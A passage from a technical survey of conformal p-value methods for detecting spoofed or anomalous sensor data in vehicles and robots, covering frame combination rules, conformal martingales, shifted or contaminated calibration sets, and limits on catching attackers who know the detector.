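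Grouping frames into windows reduces the number of decisions but does not solve the problem of repeated alarms. Separate one-second windows still require 3,600 decisions an hour, so allowing one false alarm an hour means testing each window at level 1/3,600. With Bonferroni and ten frames per window, a frame then needs a p-value of at most 1/36,000 to raise an alarm, the same threshold as when each frame is tested separately.

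The rule also determines whether the detector can catch a brief attack. Suppose falsified frames have p-values of 0.001 and clean ones have p-values of 0.5. If an attack affects one frame in a window of ten, Bonferroni gives 0.01 but the doubled mean gives 0.90. The doubled mean falls below 0.05 only once the attack fills the window, so it takes a second to detect an attack and misses shorter ones.

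Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022) compared such rules in *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, using clips of traffic signs, each filmed over 30 frames as a car approached. For each of 43 kinds of sign, they tested the hypothesis that the sign was of that kind and combined the p-values over two to nine frames. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the nominal and actual error rates for nominal levels up to 20%. The gap for single frames was 4.2 points.

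| Rule | 2 frames | 5 frames | 9 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Largest p-value | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Cauchy | 5.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Fisher | 8.6 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| Bonferroni | 9.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| Smallest p-value, calibrated on separate clips | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Fisher's poor result is expected, because the method assumes independent p-values and neighbouring frames are far from independent. Bonferroni's is more surprising, because the correction is valid under any dependence. A valid rule's error rate lies between zero and the nominal level, so its average gap over this range cannot exceed about 10 points. Bonferroni's gap was 21.6 points, so its error rate was far too high and the single-frame p-values must already have been invalid. One likely reason is that the calibration set mixed frames from clips with separate still images, while the test set contained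 only clips. Boursinos and Koutsoukos also omit the +1 in the p-value formula, so a frame can have a p-value of zero, which remains zero after Bonferroni's multiplication.

Calibrating the combined value on separate clips worked much better, because the clips show how often several frames look odd together. Longer windows also reduced errors when the classifier could reject doubtful signs. The error rate among accepted signs, averaged over different rejection rates, fell from 1.1% with single frames to 0.3% with nine-frame windows.

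*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) scores a whole window of 16 frames at once. Like iDECODe, it uses a network that learns to recognise transformations, but here the transformations affect time, such as doubling the speed, shuffling the frames or reversing their order. The network should make larger errors on unfamiliar motion, so the detector can find windows in which each frame looks normal but the sequence does not. In one test, a stuck camera kept sending the same ordinary image, which two detectors that score frames separately handled poorly. An attacker who replays old footage would pose a similar problem.

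Kaur and colleagues draw one window at random from each calibration drive to keep the calibration windows independent. If clean drives are exchangeable, a random window from a new clean drive is exchangeable with these windows. Using only one window per drive makes the calibration set very small. Their weather test had only 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be below 1/14, or 0.071.

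One method obtains smaller p-values by applying 20 random transformations to a window and combining the 20 results with Fisher's rule. Its proof treats these p-values as independent, but all 20 come from the same window, and an odd but clean window may produce large errors under every transformation. If the 20 p-values were identical, a nominal 5% alarm would flag 21% of clean windows. The real dependence may be much weaker. In a check on real driving clips with five transformations, the average false alarm rate stayed close to the nominal level, although the calibration used about 862 overlapping windows instead of one per drive.

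In the weather test, software added rain, fog, snow or darkness to simulated drives. The AUROC was 0.997 for fog, 0.989 for darkness and 0.967 for snow. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean windows, the detector reacted within 1.4 windows on average. At ten windows a second, that threshold would cause 1,800 false alarms an hour. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers one window, and that extending it to a sequence would require a new calibration set for every window.

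### One score for each drive

An engineer can instead limit the chance of any false alarm during a whole drive. The score for a drive is the highest detection score among its frames:

M = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_T).

The engineer computes M for a set of clean drives and uses these values to set the threshold for level α, as for any single score. If clean drives are exchangeable, a new one sets off an alarm with probability at most α. The frames within a drive may depend on one another in any way, because each drive contributes only one number.

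With 99 one-hour calibration drives and α = 0.01, the alarm goes off when a frame scores higher than every frame in all 99 drives. A clean one-hour drive then has at most a 1% chance of any false alarm. A frame-by-frame test at a level of one in 3.6 million, where 3.6 million is about the number of recorded frames, would use the same threshold. Treating the drives as the units keeps the guarantee valid even when frames within a drive are near copies of each other. The guarantee is marginal, and if the drives are independent, one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm probability above 2.3% per drive. Calibrating on a single one-second window from each drive would require 3,599 drives to limit false alarms to one an hour on average.

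This detector raises an alarm as soon as a single falsified frame scores above the threshold. But the threshold is the highest score in 99 hours of clean driving, which might come from low sun at the end of a tunnel, so a moderate attack could stay below it for the whole drive. Averaging the scores over each second before taking the maximum would make long, moderate attacks easier to detect but very short ones harder. New drives also have to be about as long as the calibration drives, since a longer drive has more chances to produce a high score.

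Recent robot monitors use a threshold that changes during a task. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a network to detect from a robot's internal signals when it is failing at a task, such as putting an object in a bowl. They set the threshold at time t to μ_t + b_t, where μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time and b_t is a margin. Calibrating on whole successful runs bounds the chance that a new successful run causes an alarm. This works well for tasks that follow a similar course each time, such as parking, but events in an ordinary drive do not happen at predictable times.

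Park and colleagues improved balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for failures and successes, by up to 11.7 points over the strongest earlier method of a similar kind. In their comparison, the Mahalanobis distance, a familiar score, had a balanced accuracy of 0.670 with one robot model on tasks seen in training but 0.513 on new ones, hardly better than guessing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that look for inconsistencies in a robot's behaviour and need no examples of failure.

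A whole-run score can also test whether sensors that agree are also accurate. Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, simulated a factory that locates workers with cameras and radio tags. Their monitor calls the two sensors consistent if their position estimates have stayed within 5 centimetres of each other for the past half second. Otherwise, the robot controller assumes the worker has moved as fast as possible from the last agreed position.

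They simulated 1,000 runs of 60 seconds each and scored every run by its worst moment. They found that, with probability at least 95%, the measured position in a new run is within 80 centimetres of the truth at every moment when the sensors agree. This limits how often agreement is misleading, but it does not limit false alarms. The simulation included only ordinary measurement errors, so the result does not cover an attacker who shifts both sensors together.

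### Betting against the null hypothesis

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence over the whole stream by betting that the p-values are not uniform. The detector starts with a capital of 1. Before each observation, it chooses a betting function f whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, and then multiplies its capital by f(p). After n observations the capital is

Sₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ).

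If the p-values are independent and uniform, no bet makes money on average, so a large capital is evidence of a change. Ville's inequality states that, for any c above 1,

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the detector stops betting once its capital reaches c. Its average capital is still at most 1, so the chance that it reaches c is at most 1/c. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off on a clean stream, however long the stream lasts. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use this rule to decide when a prediction model needs new training.

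Ranking each new score among all the scores so far, with random tie-breaking, gives independent p-values only if all observations in the stream are exchangeable, and consecutive frames are not.

The betting function determines how quickly the alarm can go off. One function that Vovk and colleagues use, f(p) = 1.5 − p, multiplies the capital by at most 1.5, so the capital needs at least 12 observations to reach 100. The function f(p) = 0.5/√p multiplies it by 15.8 when p is 0.001, so two such observations are enough, but one is not. The delay also depends on the score. When Vovk and colleagues switched a stream from white wines to red, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 observations across scores.

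A clean period before an attack lengthens the detection delay because the capital shrinks during that period. With f(p) = 0.5/√p, the capital's natural logarithm falls by about 0.19 per clean observation on average. After one clean minute at ten frames a second, the capital is typically around 10⁻⁵⁰, and an attack with p-values of 0.001 takes 44 frames to raise it to 100. After a clean hour, it takes about 2,500 frames, or more than four minutes.

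The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures solve this by measuring growth from every possible starting time. CUSUM uses the largest of the ratios Sₙ/Sᵢ over all earlier times i, and Shiryaev–Roberts uses their sum. The average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations, but a false alarm will usually happen eventually. With c = 36,000, the average wait is at least an hour at ten frames a second. Also at this setting, four frames with p-values of 0.001 set off the alarm, however long the clean period before them.

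At one false alarm an hour, the alarm can react to an attack within 0.4 seconds, but an odd, harmless scene could also set it off within those four frames. An engineer could reduce the dependence between frames by using only one frame every five seconds, with c = 720 to keep the same average wait between false alarms. An attack would then have to cover three sampled frames to trigger the alarm, so it would have to last at least ten seconds. A one-second attack would fall between samples four times out of five.

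Ranking each new score against all earlier ones has another drawback, because scores from a long attack gradually join the comparison set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) therefore keeps the calibration set fixed. An unlucky set would skew every later p-value in the same direction, so the method subtracts a correction from each bet's return to cover the possible error. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence that the correction is large enough, a standard version of it lets the capital grow on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.039.

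Their method also divides the initial capital among bets that start at different times, so some of it remains when a change occurs. After 4,000 to 8,000 clean inputs, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales. Liu and colleagues prove that if a method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the clean period.

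These refinements do not make neighbouring frames independent. Liu and colleagues assume independent scores, as does much of *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026). *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) stresses that a conformal martingale's guarantee depends on the scores being exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values to adapt the monitor to changing conditions. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend martingales for detecting changes in a process, not as a replacement for testing individual outliers.

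### Whole episodes as observations

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) avoids the dependence between frames by treating each episode, such as one aircraft's trip along a runway, as a single observation. A network compares each new episode with an older, held-back one and predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time. A correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so reaching 100 takes 13 episodes even if every prediction is correct. The method cannot react to an attack within one episode, and Luo and colleagues do not intend it to.

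The proof of the 1% limit has a gap. It assumes that the guesses are exchangeable and that each has a 50% chance of being right. These assumptions allow all the guesses to be right together half the time, so the alarm could go off with probability 50%. Each guess must have a 50% chance of being right given all the earlier ones. Using each held-back episode only once would ensure this, so a long deployment needs many held-back episodes.

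*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs one such monitor on camera images and another on the system's outputs to distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment. In a flight simulator, this method detected camera noise after 14.9 observations on average and a new airport after 21.7, compared with 38.1 and 62.8 for an ordinary conformal martingale. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 repetitions. Each monitor has at most a 1% probability of raising a false alarm, so the pair has at most a 2% probability.

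### How many tests used an attack

These studies include eleven tests on streams from vehicles, robots or a factory floor, and only one involved deliberate manipulation. None used lidar data.

| What the test examined | Number | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual weather, scenes or motion, or gradual degradation | 5 | Added weather and darkness; skidding cars; braking in rain; aircraft in slowly worsening conditions; aircraft at a new airport |
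| Noisy or faulty sensors | 3 | Stuck camera; noisy aircraft camera; location errors in a factory |
| Failed robot tasks | 1 | Robot arms |
| Ordinary data | 1 | Traffic signs |
| Deliberate manipulation | 1 | Lines painted on the road |

The rain and painted-line tests both come from Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. They observed that a martingale on raw frames keeps growing even in clean driving, because the frames are correlated. One of their detectors therefore uses only the last N frames and computes

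M_t = the average, over ε from 0 to 1, of the product of ε × p^(ε − 1) for those frames.

The first detector raises an alarm when the logarithm of M_t passes a threshold. A second detector replaces the N frames with N slightly different reconstructions of the current frame and adds up the evidence over time. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, so Ville's inequality does not bound false alarms here.

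In the first test, a simulated car had to brake for a stationary vehicle. The detectors caught all 92 episodes with heavy rain, after an average of 12 to 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second. They raised false alarms in zero to two of the 108 clean episodes, depending on the settings. If the clean episodes lasted about seven seconds each, like the example in the paper, they add up to about 13 minutes of driving. Even with no false alarms in 13 minutes, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

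A single false alarm suggests that the frames depend strongly on one another. It occurred with windows of 20 frames and a threshold of 16. If the p-values were independent and uniform, at most one window in about nine million would pass that threshold, and the clean episodes contained only about 15,000 windows. Nearly identical frames are the likeliest explanation, although Cai and Koutsoukos also leave the +1 out of their p-value formula, which makes the p-values slightly too small.

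In the attack, black lines on a simulated road made a self-driving network steer off course. The detectors flagged all 105 attacked episodes. But Cai and Koutsoukos report no results for clean episodes with this driving network, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The calibration set had only 127 images, from two kinds of weather. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar road marking would also have flagged all 105 episodes.

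The car crashed in 69 of the 105 episodes, so 36 alarms were for attacks that did not cause a crash. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) argue that an unusual input does not necessarily make a system unsafe, and propose monitoring safety directly. That would avoid braking for harmless paint, but a monitor that checks only for danger could also leave a failed attack unreported, and the attacker could then try again.

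## Changed conditions and contaminated calibration data

A conformal p-value only tests whether an input comes from the same source as the calibration set, so a lidar detector calibrated on dry roads may flag unmanipulated scans taken in rain. Replacing the lidar with a newer model can have the same effect.

Suppose the scores of clean scans on dry roads follow a standard normal distribution. Rain raises every score by one standard deviation, while a new sensor increases the spread of the scores by 20% without changing their average. The table shows how these changes affect two alarms calibrated on dry roads, at ten scans a second.

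| Clean scans | False alarm probability, 1% alarm | False alarms an hour, alarm set for one an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roads | 1.0% | 1 |
| Rain | 9.2% | 44 |
| New sensor | 2.6% | 14 |

A small shift affects the stricter alarm more, because it multiplies the probability of very high scores. More scans on dry roads would not help, since they would only make the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

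A change that lowers the scores is harder to notice because it causes fewer alarms. If a quieter sensor lowered every score by one standard deviation, the 1% alarm would catch 37% instead of 75% of attacks that used to score three standard deviations above the clean average.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect of outdated calibration in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Detectors calibrated on training data at a nominal 10% flagged 19.4% of benign test inputs, compared with 10.0% after calibration on held-out test inputs. The excess came from a change in the spread of the features, so correcting for a shift in their average removed none of it. Some of the excess may come from the low scores that training data tend to get, so MADE's excess false alarms in unfamiliar scenes are a clearer example of changed conditions.

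The most reliable fix is to collect a new calibration set under the new conditions. This may be the only sound option after a sensor replacement, but collecting thousands of independent clean scans takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the old data.

### Weighting the calibration set

Weighted conformal p-values can help if the calibration set includes the new conditions in the wrong proportions. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, apply them to outlier detection, among other problems. Each input gets a weight w, the likelihood ratio, which is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. For a new input x, the p-value is

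p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high as x) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

To see why the weights work, suppose we have the n + 1 inputs but do not know which one is new. If conditions have not changed, each input is equally likely to be the new one. If rain has become more common, each input's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so a wet scan is more likely to be new than a dry scan. The weighted p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all inputs that score at least as high as x. A benign input therefore still has a probability of at most t of receiving a p-value of t or less.

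For example, suppose a calibration set has 900 dry scans and 100 wet ones, but half of all driving is now in wet conditions. Each wet scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry scan gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 12 wet and 3 dry calibration scans score at least as high as a new wet scan, the ordinary p-value is 16/1001, or 0.016. The weighted p-value is (5 + 60 + 1.7)/(5 + 1000), or 0.066, so an alarm set at the 5% level no longer goes off.

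This method assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed. Scans taken in wet conditions must look the same as they did during calibration, so weights based on the weather cannot correct for a new sensor that changes every scan. The method also assumes that every kind of benign input that occurs now could have occurred during calibration. If the calibration drives never included snow, no weighting can show what clean scans look like in snow.

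The guarantee also holds only on average over the new mix of wet and dry scans, so an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate could still wrongly flag nearly 10% of wet scans and almost no dry ones.

### The costs of weighting

Weighting makes the calibration data less informative. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total calibration weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example it is about 360, so the 1,000 scans are roughly as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

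Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that this number can mislead, because power depends on how much weight the highest-scoring calibration inputs carry. The smallest possible p-value also differs between inputs. It is 5/1005, or 0.005, for a wet scan and about 0.0006 for a dry one. An alarm set at 0.1% could therefore never flag a wet scan, however extreme its score. Flagging one would take 4,995 calibration scans in the same proportions, instead of the usual 999.

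Testing a batch is harder too, because weighted p-values may not be PRDS, the form of positive dependence that the BH rule's FDR guarantee relies on. With unequal weights, a benign input can get a small p-value because the calibration set happens to contain few heavily weighted inputs, rather than because the calibration scores are low. That shortage can raise other p-values. Jin and Candès's analysis implies that PRDS is most likely to fail when high-scoring inputs also have large weights, as wet scans do here.

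Their alternative, weighted conformalized selection, tests each input j in a batch of m separately. It temporarily moves j into the calibration set, recomputes the other p-values and runs BH with the p-value of j set to zero. If BH flags R inputs, j remains a candidate only if its original p-value is at most αR/m. A final pruning step, which can be randomized, removes some candidates. The procedure limits the FDR for any sample size if the weights are known and the inputs are independent.

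In practice the extra work may change little. In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and batches of 1,000, Jin and Candès found that plain BH had nearly the same power and also kept the FDR below the target. On data from a bank's marketing calls, the two methods disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 inputs.

Errors in the weights are a more serious concern. An engineer knows the weights exactly only after choosing the calibration data by a known rule, such as deliberately recording extra wet drives. Otherwise, the engineer has to estimate them from separate data. If γ is the largest factor by which any estimated weight is wrong, Jin and Candès bound the FDR by the expected value of

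αγ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1)/m).

For a 10% target and a batch of 1,000, weights that are wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 raise the bound to 22.5%, and a factor of up to 2 raises it to 40%. If the weights are estimated from recent, unchecked scans that include attacks, the estimate may also count those attacks as part of the new benign mix.

### Comparing an input with similar conditions

Localized p-values address the uneven treatment of wet and dry scans by comparing each new input mainly with calibration inputs from similar conditions. They test whether the score is unusual for those conditions, so the same amount of flicker might be acceptable in heavy rain but suspicious on a dry road.

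Weighting each calibration scan by how close its rainfall was to that of the new scan is not valid in finite samples, because the new scan always sits at the centre and gets the largest weight. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by drawing a random reference point near the new scan's conditions and weighting every scan, including the new one, by how close it is to that point. Since the engineer knows how the point was drawn, these weights are exact likelihood ratios.

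As with other weighted p-values, the cost is a smaller effective sample. If only 50 of 1,000 calibration scans come from similar rain, the p-value depends mostly on those 50. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, reduce this cost with a newer method. For each new input, the method takes these steps:

1. It adds the new input to the calibration set.
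2. For every input in this enlarged set, it estimates the share of inputs in similar conditions that score no higher.
3. It ranks the new input's estimated share against those of the calibration inputs, which gives an ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a scan taken in rain and a scan taken on a dry road each score higher than 99% of scans from similar conditions. Both get a value of 0.99, so the method can compare them directly. The final ranking uses the whole calibration set, so the smallest possible p-value is again 1/(n + 1). The method also uses the other inputs in the batch to improve the estimates in the second step, correcting for possible anomalies among them. The p-value stays valid because the estimation treats the new input and the calibration inputs alike.

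These p-values are not PRDS either, so the method uses a selection procedure similar to that of Jin and Candès. The next table shows the share of anomalies found in two public data sets at a target FDR of 20%. The residual score measures prediction error, and the quantile score measures how far a value lies outside a predicted range.

| Data and score | Ordinary p-values | Localized, 2024 | Localized, 2026 |
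|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, residual | 56.5% | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| House prices, quantile | 52.9% | 52.0% | 64.2% |
| Bicycle rentals, residual | 25.8% | 39.3% | 57.3% |
| Bicycle rentals, quantile | 38.3% | 38.8% | 50.2% |

With the quantile score, which already adjusts for conditions, the 2024 method gains almost nothing over ordinary p-values. Its FDR on the bicycle data also exceeded the target, reaching 20.9% and 23.8%, which Wu and colleagues link to dependence over time. The 2026 method stayed below 20% throughout. But the house price test favours localized methods, because the anomalies were the houses with the highest scores within each of two price groups.

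The FDR theorem for the 2026 method assumes that the mix of conditions has not changed, so it does not guarantee FDR control when roads go from mostly dry to mostly wet. Localization may still help, because if the estimated shares were perfect, benign inputs would have the same distribution of values in every condition and the mix would not matter. Wu and colleagues report that the method kept its FDR below the target under some shifts of this kind. The method can take up to 30 seconds to process a few hundred inputs on one processor core, so it is better suited to reviewing logged data than to deciding whether to flag the current frame.

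### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

The calibration data discussed so far were clean but outdated. Calibration data can also contain unnoticed anomalies, such as scans from a loose sensor or an earlier attack. Such contamination usually prevents false alarms.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration scans are anomalies and all 30 score higher than every clean scan. An alarm set at the 5% level goes off when a new score exceeds the 50th largest calibration score, which is the 20th largest among the 970 clean scans. The false alarm probability is therefore 20/971, or about 2.1%, instead of 5%.

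A stricter alarm can lose much of its power. At the 2% level, a new scan must exceed the 20th largest calibration score, which belongs to an anomaly hidden in the calibration set. If new attacks resemble the hidden anomalies, the detector catches 20 out of 31 on average, or 65%. At the 0.5% level, it catches 16%. With a clean calibration set, either alarm would catch all of them.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. With n₀ clean inputs and n₁ anomalies in the calibration set, the false alarm probability at level α is at most

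α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of hidden anomalies that score at or below the alarm threshold. The test is therefore conservative if F is less than 1 − α, as it is for any reasonably accurate score. If the hidden anomalies tend to score lower than clean inputs, contamination can raise the false alarm probability instead.

Slight contamination can raise the error level only a little, even in the worst case. Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2026) note in *Conformal robust set estimation* that when a share η of the data is contaminated, the error level can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η). For example, a detector that flags 5% of a mixture that is 97% clean flags at most 5/97, or about 5.15%, of the clean inputs, which happens when every flag falls on a clean input. The main risk of a slightly contaminated calibration set is therefore lower detection power.

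### Why removing suspicious points can backfire

An engineer who deletes the highest-scoring calibration scans to restore the lost power may also delete clean ones, which lowers the alarm threshold and causes more false alarms. Suppose all 1,000 scans are clean and the engineer removes the top 30. A 2% alarm based on the remaining 970 goes off when a new score exceeds the 19th largest, which was the 49th largest before the deletion. The false alarm probability is then 4.9%.

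Bashari and colleagues propose checking the highest-scoring calibration inputs by hand and removing only confirmed anomalies. They compared this method with automatic removal on six image collections, using CIFAR-10 photographs as benign data and a target false alarm probability of 1%. The table gives results for contamination rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, in that order. Power is relative to the untouched calibration set.

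| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarm rate | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Remove the highest scores automatically | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Check the 50 highest scores by hand | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| Remove every anomaly (ideal) | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Automatic removal failed because it removed the wrong inputs, even though it removed exactly as many as there were anomalies. Its power was higher partly because it raised alarms more readily. Checking 50 inputs by hand gave nearly the ideal result when contamination was low. Checking 50 random inputs and calibrating on only the clean ones gave no power, because the smallest possible p-value was about 1/51, above the 1% alarm level.

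The theorem for manual checking guarantees approximate validity if the number of checked inputs is at most α(n + 1). With 50 checks and α = 1%, that requires at least 4,999 calibration inputs, although Bashari and colleagues found that the error limit also held in experiments that broke this condition. Those experiments used correct labels, but a person checking a lidar scan might miss a few spoofed points.

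*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) studies prediction sets and finds that automatically removing suspected anomalies from the calibration data helps only if the removal rule keeps clean inputs much more often than anomalies. More calibration data does not fix a poor rule. Whatever the cleaning method, the engineer can verify the result on separate inputs known to be clean. For example, if 5 of 1,000 independent clean scans set off the alarm, the engineer can be 95% confident that the false alarm probability is below about 1.05%.

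### Detectors that update their own reference data

Some detectors add recent inputs to their reference data without human review to keep up with changing conditions. One type keeps a dictionary of suspected anomalies and gives higher scores to inputs that resemble its entries. Another stores inputs that look benign.

A detector can contaminate such a dictionary with its own additions. The detectors that Balachandran studied add a fixed fraction of each batch, so when a batch contains no anomalies, they add slightly unusual benign inputs. Similar benign inputs then score higher, so the detectors add more of them.

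Balachandran models this feedback with the dictionary's impurity ρ, the share of entries that are actually benign. The expected share of benign inputs among the next additions is roughly

q(ρ) = a + bρ.

Here a is the error rate with a pure dictionary, and b measures how strongly past mistakes cause new ones. Impurity rises when q(ρ) is greater than ρ and falls when it is smaller, so for b below 1 impurity settles at a/(1 − b), or at 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. With a = 0.05, it settles at 10% for b = 0.5 and at 50% for b = 0.9. If b is 1 or more, any a above zero eventually makes the dictionary almost entirely benign.

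None of the 96 settings crossed that threshold. The measured values of b were between 0.93 and 0.96, but with a near 0.05, these were high enough for almost complete poisoning. They were so close to 1 largely because the detectors always added a fixed fraction of each batch.

Rare anomalies that arrive in bursts make the problem worse because most batches then contain only benign inputs. With 1% anomalies in bursts, the dictionary reduced the AUROC in all 96 settings. Across bursty streams with up to 10% anomalies, the average AUROC loss was 0.163, and more than 90% of the dictionary entries were benign. A repeat with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. Detectors that stored benign-looking inputs lost only about 0.03.

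Balachandran also reports that the model predicted the anomaly rate at which poisoning sets in for all 96 settings. This check is coarse because the tests used only four anomaly rates, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of about three.

### A frozen reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, breaks the feedback by using a fixed reserve of benign inputs. The detector computes a conformal p-value for each new input against this reserve, using a fixed score function. It then converts the p-values to e-values and applies e-BH to decide which inputs to add to the dictionary. At the settings tested, an input needs a p-value of about 0.006 or less to be added. The dictionary has no influence on this decision, so earlier mistakes cannot cause new ones.

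In the main experiments, the share of benign entries never exceeded 11.1%. At a nominal level of 10%, the false alarm rate averaged 5.6% and reached at most 12.1% in a single run.

However, the dictionary did not improve detection. WARDEN divides its false alarm allowance equally between the original score and similarity to the dictionary. For the detectors tested, using the whole allowance for the original score, without any updating, would have increased the share of anomalies caught by a median of 11 percentage points.

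### Recalibrating without labels

A frozen reserve also loses its guarantee once benign inputs no longer resemble it. To address this, Balachandran proposes a second method, CDC, which resets the alarm threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. It estimates an upper limit for the share of anomalies among them, then flags a smaller share of inputs than the target false-alarm rate, in case every flag is a false alarm. With a 10% target and an upper limit of 20% anomalies, at most 8% of recent inputs may exceed the threshold. A margin for sampling error lowers this to about 5.8% for 4,000 inputs at a 95% confidence setting.

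In 1,695 test runs with outdated calibration, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and never exceeded 7.5%. CDC caught a median of 67% as many anomalies as a threshold calibrated on current benign data, and 63% in a repeat with new random seeds.

The sampling margin makes the method impractical for strict alarms. For a 0.1% alarm with the same upper limit, the margin must be below 0.08 percentage points, which takes about 2.9 million recent inputs. At ten frames a second, that is 80 hours of driving, and the calculation treats the frames as independent. The estimated upper limit on anomalies also depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels. An engineer can instead fix a maximum share of anomalies in advance, but the guarantee then fails if the real share is higher.

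Balachandran proves that some loss of power is unavoidable without labels or further assumptions. Suppose high scores become more common. The benign data may have changed, or anomalies that look like the oddest benign inputs may have arrived. Both explanations can produce exactly the same unlabelled data. If anomalies make up a share π of the inputs in the second case, a method that keeps false alarms at or below α in the first case can catch at most a share

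α / (π + α(1 − π))

of them. For a 10% alarm and 5% anomalies, this is 69%. For a 0.1% alarm and 1% anomalies, it is only 9%.

This limit applies to the hardest anomalies, and a detector can do better against inputs that look nothing like benign data. An engineer can also use information other than the scores, such as a rain sensor or a maintenance record, to check whether conditions changed when the scores rose and to help select a suitable calibration set. Evidence of a change would not rule out an attack that began at the same time.

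## Attackers who know the detector

The limit on false alarms holds even if an attacker has copies of the detector's score function, calibration scores and alarm threshold, because it concerns only benign inputs. Falsifying other scans does not change how a clean scan ranks against the calibration set. This assumes that the attacker cannot alter the calibration data. Anomalies hidden in that data usually make a detector raise too few alarms, but Bashari and colleagues warn that this may not hold if an adversary chose them.

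Conformal p-values come with a guarantee on the false alarm rate, but not on the rate of missed attacks. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can evade detection with any harmful scan that scores at or below it. The proof of validity assumes that the new scan is exchangeable with the calibration scans, so it does not cover scans that an attacker chose for their effect.

Detection power has an upper limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If d is this distance between the scores of clean and manipulated scans, a detector with a false alarm probability of α catches at most a fraction α + d of the attacks. With d = 0.1, a detector with a 1% false alarm probability catches at most 11% of attacks, whatever rule turns the scores into a decision. If the attacker can reproduce the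 clean score distribution exactly, d is 0 and the same detector catches 1% of attacks.

### Ordinary scores under every combination rule

Combining p-values does not help if every score is ordinary. Suppose a spoofed scan lands in the middle of the calibration set on three scores, so that each p-value is 0.5. The combined p-value is then too high to flag the scan at any usable alarm level. The Simes and Cauchy rules give 0.5, Fisher's rule gives 0.66, the Simes rule with the harmonic factor gives 0.92, and Bonferroni and the three averages give 1 or more.

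The same holds more generally, because raising a p-value never lowers the combined p-value under any of these rules. An attacker who knows the rule can work out how unusual the scores can be without triggering an alarm. For equal p-values, the table shows the value they must exceed to avoid an alarm at the 5% level.

| Rule | 3 scores | 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.017 | 0.0045 |
| Simes with harmonic factor | 0.027 | 0.017 |
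| Simes, Cauchy | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fisher | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Fisher's rule leaves the least room for an attack that disturbs every score slightly, but its false alarm limit needs independent scores.

A merged score can sometimes flag an input whose individual scores are all ordinary. For example, if two scores nearly always rise together in rain, a scan where one is fairly high and the other fairly low may be rare, and an engineer could build a score that measures this mismatch. But an attacker who knows about the new score can try to keep it ordinary too.

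### Whether more scores leave less room

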